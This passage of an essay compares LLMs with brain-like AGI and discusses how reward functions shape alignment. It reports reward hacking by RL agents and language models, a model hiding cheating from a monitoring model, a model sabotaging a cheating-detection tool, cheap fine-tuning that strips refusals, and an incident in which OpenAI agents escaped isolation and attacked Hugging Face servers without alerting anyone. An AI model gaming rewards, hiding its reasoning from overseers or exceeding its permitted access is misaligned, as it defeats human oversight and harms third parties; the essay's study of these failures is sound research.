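The sceptics' best evidence came the same month, from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to identify the key findings, and preferred their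 own work to better work by people. One organisation's tasks can't represent all professional work, but these faults would matter in most jobs that require judgement.

| Claim about LLMs | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| They can't go beyond what people already know | False in mathematics, less clear where no program can check the answer |
| They can't cope with an unfamiliar situation without instructions | False for the games in ARC-AGI-3 |
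| They can't match skilled staff at open-ended work | Still true on Epoch AI's tasks |
| They can't learn continually by changing their weights | Still true of most products, with partial exceptions such as Cursor's |
| They need far more text and energy to train than a person | Still true |
| They can't build a large company without human help | Still true, as far as anyone has reported |

The remaining claims about the limits of LLMs describe what LLMs have not done yet, which doesn't prove that they can't do it. Such gaps can close quickly, as when models went from under 1% to over 60% on ARC-AGI-3 in six months. Continual learning is the gap most likely to require a new design, because it has a known cause in catastrophic forgetting, where training on new data overwrites what a model learned earlier.

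### Mixed outcomes

Both answers might turn out to be right, if AI researchers arrive at brain-like algorithms without studying brains. Temporal-difference learning is a precedent, since Sutton published it before anyone had interpreted dopamine as carrying the prediction error it uses. Developers are now working on memory, continual learning and world models because users need what they make possible, whether or not brains have them. If this work leads to brain-like algorithms, neuroscience would mainly serve the second purpose that Hassabis and colleagues gave it, helping engineers recognise when a method is worth more effort.

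This kind of convergence is more likely where machines and animals face the same problems. Marblestone told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. A robot that has to handle objects and predict what people will do might need solutions like the brain's, but a system that predicts how proteins fold is much less likely to need them.

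The next design could also come from AI systems themselves. Some researchers expect automated AI researchers within a year or two, and an LLM that can't learn continually might still invent a system that can. Marblestone accepts this in principle but doubts it will happen soon, because he thinks going outside the current paradigm will be hard for LLMs. The mathematical results make his doubt less convincing, but Epoch AI's finding that models reuse existing ideas supports it.

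In a search for learning algorithms, each candidate would be easier to check than a business plan but harder to check than a proof. An AI researcher could train a small network with each candidate and measure the loss. But results from small networks can mislead, as they did for the Forward-Forward algorithm, so confirming a promising candidate would take large, expensive training runs.

Companies still have people searching for new architectures. OpenAI, for example, recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study them. If AI systems join the search, they could also read the neuroscience literature and test far more of its ideas than people have had time to try.

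## Would a brain-like design be easier or harder to align?

Aligning an AI means giving it the motives its designers intended. A brain-like AGI would probably be harder to align than LLMs have been so far. LLMs pick up many of their habits from human text, whereas a brain-like AGI would get its motives from reward signals that nobody yet knows how to write. This difference is shrinking as developers use more reward to train LLMs. Some neuroscientists are more hopeful because a few inborn drives in the brain control a much larger system for life. This control does last, but it can still lead to results the designer did not want.

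### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be ruthless unless someone has a new idea about how to prevent it. He restated the worry in December 2026, in *My AGI safety research*, and says it has hardly changed since 2019. He gives the full argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025):

1. A brain-like AGI would learn what to want from its reward function, the part of the program that determines what counts as reward. Its programmers would have to write that function.
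2. People are kind largely because inborn social drives make other people's happiness and approval rewarding. An intelligent agent without such drives could understand kindness and have no reason to practise it.
3. Nobody knows how to write the equivalent of those drives in code.
4. LLMs mostly avoid the problem because they learn by imitating people. A brain-like AGI would not learn that way.

He concludes that such a system would treat people like any other part of its surroundings and would act friendly only while that was useful.

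The reward function matters in a system of this kind. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes imagines a program like AlphaZero that earns 1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. If a programmer swaps the two numbers, the program becomes superhuman at losing. Yet he says a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

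People might not have to write the function by hand. One reader of that essay pointed out that LLM developers already use a second model to judge answers against written principles, and turn its verdicts into rewards. A brain-like AGI could have a similar judge. But a judge can only respond to what it detects. Byrnes notes that a penalty for lying sounds much better than a penalty for getting caught lying, but in practice they are the same rule.

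Suppose a system gains 1 point for a lie but loses 5 if the judge notices. A clumsy lie that the judge catches 90% of the time scores 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 on average. A subtle lie that the judge catches 10% of the time scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Training would therefore discourage clumsy lies and encourage subtle ones.

Byrnes supports his claim about social drives with an example. You see Ahmed stand in a queue and come away with ice cream. If you want ice cream, you have learned how to get it. But nothing you saw would make you care whether Ahmed enjoys his, unless you already had some drive to care. Psychopathy is the best evidence that kindness needs such a drive and that general intelligence doesn't produce it alone. Some people with the condition reason well, make elaborate plans and can explain what is fair, but they hardly care about being fair.

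Some of his readers reply that people get much of their morality from culture and from reasoning about it. They have a point, since people with much the same inborn drives have both defended slavery and abolished it. But culture has more influence on someone who already wants other people's approval. Social drives are probably necessary for human kindness but not enough, so a designer who copied them would also have to worry about what the AI learned afterwards.

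### Copying social drives

In another essay, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function can produce agents that aren't ruthless. He has spent years trying to work out how those instincts operate, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) he considers copying two of them. The first, Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. The second, Approval Reward, is the same response to a friend's feelings about you, and it leads to pride, a self-image and respect for social norms. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

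Sympathy Reward alone could go badly wrong. An AGI that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward is meant to prevent this, because an agent that took pride in respecting people's wishes would not do it. Either drive could also apply to the wrong things. People seem to recognise one another through inborn cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking. With poorly chosen cues, an AGI might care as little about people as people care about bacteria, or it might devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears.

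Byrnes is less sure whether Approval Reward would survive a large difference in power between an AI and humans. He says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, but a superintelligence might know that nobody could catch it. He also points out that people sometimes act according to how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. We can't answer the question from human history, because even dictators depend on other people and a superintelligence might not.

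Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, an AI could be safe without the human-like drives Byrnes asks for. But the programmers of a brain-like AGI would still need a reward that made it follow instructions, and the problem of undetected lies would apply to that reward too.

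### Imitation as a source of safety

During pretraining, a model learns to produce the kind of text it is trained on. If the next word in a passage is "sorry", the model becomes more likely to produce "sorry" in similar circumstances. Byrnes argues that people don't imitate in this way. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like, but takes it up only if something makes it attractive. Seeing someone they admire do it might make it more attractive, and seeing someone they despise do it might make it less so.

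Adam Marblestone also thinks imitation has made AI safer. He told Transformer that models trained on a vast sample of human writing pick up roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust to make the models honest and helpful. He thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" by building LLMs first, because a design based on neuroscience might be quite dangerous.

The standard illustration of the alternative is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles to hit them. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. An agent trained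 to imitate those players would probably have raced to the finish.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six opposing arguments, most of which involve a subroutine taking control of the imitator. Their conclusion is only about extinction. An imitator can still do lesser harm, because human text includes threats and fraud. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users.

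It also applies only to systems that get their behaviour from imitation. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that this was 99% true of LLMs, and illustrated the point with partly invented numbers. A model with random weights might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a certain difficult proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in the total increase, or 95%.

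This is a reasonable way to measure where a model's ability comes from, but a poor way to measure its safety, because once a model can write both an honest proof and a convincing fake, a small amount of further training can determine which one it writes.

### Reward hacking in language models

The boat was reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, gives the example of a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it detects a mess and therefore avoids looking at messy rooms. He expects such failures because he thinks digital machines aren't alive and so have no real motives. On his view, copying the brain's reward functions would solve only part of the problem. It is hard to think of an experiment that would test this, and a system can do damage whether or not its motives are real.

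Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to weaken the protection that LLMs get from imitation. Suppose that after pretraining, 60% of a model's tendencies are reliably friendly, 2% are friendly only until there is something to gain from betrayal, and 38% are rude or incoherent. Rewarding friendly answers removes the last group but leaves the other two in the same ratio, 30 to 1, because they look alike. Suppose each round of training on difficult tasks then favours the treacherous tendencies by a factor of 1.5. The ratio falls to 20 to 1 after one round, and after nine rounds the treacherous tendencies are in the majority. Careful developers could reduce that factor, for example by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but Byrnes doesn't know whether they can remove the bias altogether.

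Two experiments from 2025 show the problem in practice. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned tricks such as ending the program before the tests could run. A second model caught 95% of these tricks when it could read the first model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. The team then penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intent to cheat. When the penalty was too strong, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. An LLM therefore behaved as Byrnes's example of the undetected lie predicts.

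In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, a team mostly from Anthropic, trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat at programming tests. They then gave it reinforcement learning on real training tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

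In another version of the training, the instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The likely explanation is that people who cheat in human writing tend to do other bad things too, so a model that learns to cheat also learns the other behaviour, and permission to cheat breaks that link. Imitation can therefore spread bad behaviour as well as good. The team had taught the model the cheats and picked tasks that allowed them, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

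The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), an essay by Anthony Zador, describes a much larger failure outside the laboratory in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke out and began to communicate. Roughly 700 joined an attack lasting several days on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Almost none of the agents tried to alert a human. One wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went back to work when another urged it on.

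Learning from an enormous amount of human text did not stop these agents. Imitation still gives LLMs a better starting point than a brain-like AGI would have, but the difference is now one of degree.

### The argument from hunger

Zador uses the incident to argue for copying the brain. He says a system knows that an action would do harm if it holds that information, but cares only if the information affects its behaviour. By these definitions, the Hugging Face agents knew but did not care. He argues that in a brain, a small set of wants has lasting control over a much larger cognitive system, and that AI developers could learn from this.

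Experiments on hunger show how small the controlling part can be. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson used light to activate one type of neuron in the hypothalamus of mice. Activating 800 of these neurons made the mice eat voraciously within minutes. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so roughly one in 90,000 was enough to change the animal's behavior.

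An LLM's good behaviour is easier to remove than an animal's innate drives. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that further training on 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with many harmful requests. But the comparison is biased in the brain's favour, because further training edits a model's weights directly, while an animal's ordinary experience doesn't include anyone editing its synapses. When experimenters intervened directly in the hypothalamus, they could override a mouse's normal appetite too.

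Hunger also ends when an animal has eaten enough, whereas the boat's reward for collecting points had no such limit. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests a similar approach for AI. If a model has an unintended preference that takes little to satisfy, its developers could satisfy it, which might reduce reward hacking. However, a satisfied model might try less hard, or more ambitious goals might start to drive its behavior. The approach also would not make an AI system safe once that system was far more powerful than humanity.

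The main weakness of the argument from hunger is that a drive's lasting control is useful only if the drive leads to the right result. Appetite evolved where food was often scarce, and it still controls what people eat. Yet more than a billion people had obesity in 2022, according to the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, a research network. Addiction is a worse example of a drive leading to the wrong result, because people come to want something more than they like it.

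Direct brain stimulation can override hunger. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current into certain parts of their own brains. In a 1965 experiment, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press for food or for stimulation. Some chose stimulation even though they were starving.

People's motives also vary widely, although their drives come from much the same genome. Hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. A 2021 review by Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that about 1.2% of adults meet the criteria for psychopathy on the most widely respected test. A society can cope with that because the other 99% can restrain the psychopaths. AI developers run many copies of one system, so if its drives were faulty, every copy would share the fault.

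Neuroscience might help with safety in other ways. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, starts from the observation that people cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore without much danger and cooperate. It proposes training artificial networks partly on brain recordings to make them harder to fool, and using neuroscience methods to work out what they are doing. LLM developers could do both without building anything brain-like. The paper also suggests inferring the brain's own loss and reward functions from data, which is closer to what Byrnes needs. That would require a much better understanding of the hypothalamus and brainstem than anyone has now.

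### Reward and what an agent wants

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) against assuming that an agent wants its reward, though we have described agents that way so far for convenience. In most reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training program uses to change the agent's weights. These changes strengthen whatever computations led to the reward, and those computations need not include any thought about reward.

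Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot earns 1 for binning rubbish and would earn 10 for pressing the button itself. If it bins rubbish in half its trials and has never touched the button, binning contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to what it learns, and the button contributes 0 × 10 = 0. Even a clever robot may have learned what the button does without being motivated to press it, because training has reinforced only thoughts about rubbish. If it pressed the button by accident in one trial in a thousand, the button would contribute 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. Each press would make another more likely, so the habit could grow.

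People don't generally pursue dopamine. They pursue food, friends and success at work, and most don't want an electrode in the brain, even if they know how it affected rats. Likewise, an AI trained on a score doesn't necessarily want the score. The boat may only have learned a habit of circling. If OpenAI had removed the three targets, an agent that wanted points would have looked for others, while one with a habit might have kept circling the empty lagoon.

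Turner's point also means that a perfect reward function might not be enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), he and his colleagues gave a model programming problems and instructions that encouraged cheating. They threw away every answer that cheated and trained the model on the honest ones, without the instructions. It then cheated more often than before, apparently because the honest answers still contained traces of the thinking that the instructions had encouraged. The permission experiment at Anthropic also suggests that rewards aren't all that matters, since identical rewards for identical cheating had different effects on the model's character.

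Byrnes accepts part of this, saying that a brain-like AGI would pursue its reward function "or at least something vaguely related" to it. His older essay *The alignment problem* describes two ways to fail. The inborn drives may reward the wrong things, or the AGI may learn to find attractive plans that don't match what the drives reward. Turner's argument is mostly about the second, and it doesn't guarantee that the learned motives will be good.

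His argument is also less reassuring for systems that think about how people train them. An LLM has read about reward and grading, so it can think about the grader before it succeeds, and training can then reinforce those thoughts along with the success. This may already be happening. When METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face attack, it found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to learn how the test was scored.

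A brain-like AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran, so if it accidentally pressed a button that triggered its reward, that one press might be enough to start a habit. An LLM's weights normally stop changing when training ends, so pressing a reward button it found later could not reinforce anything.
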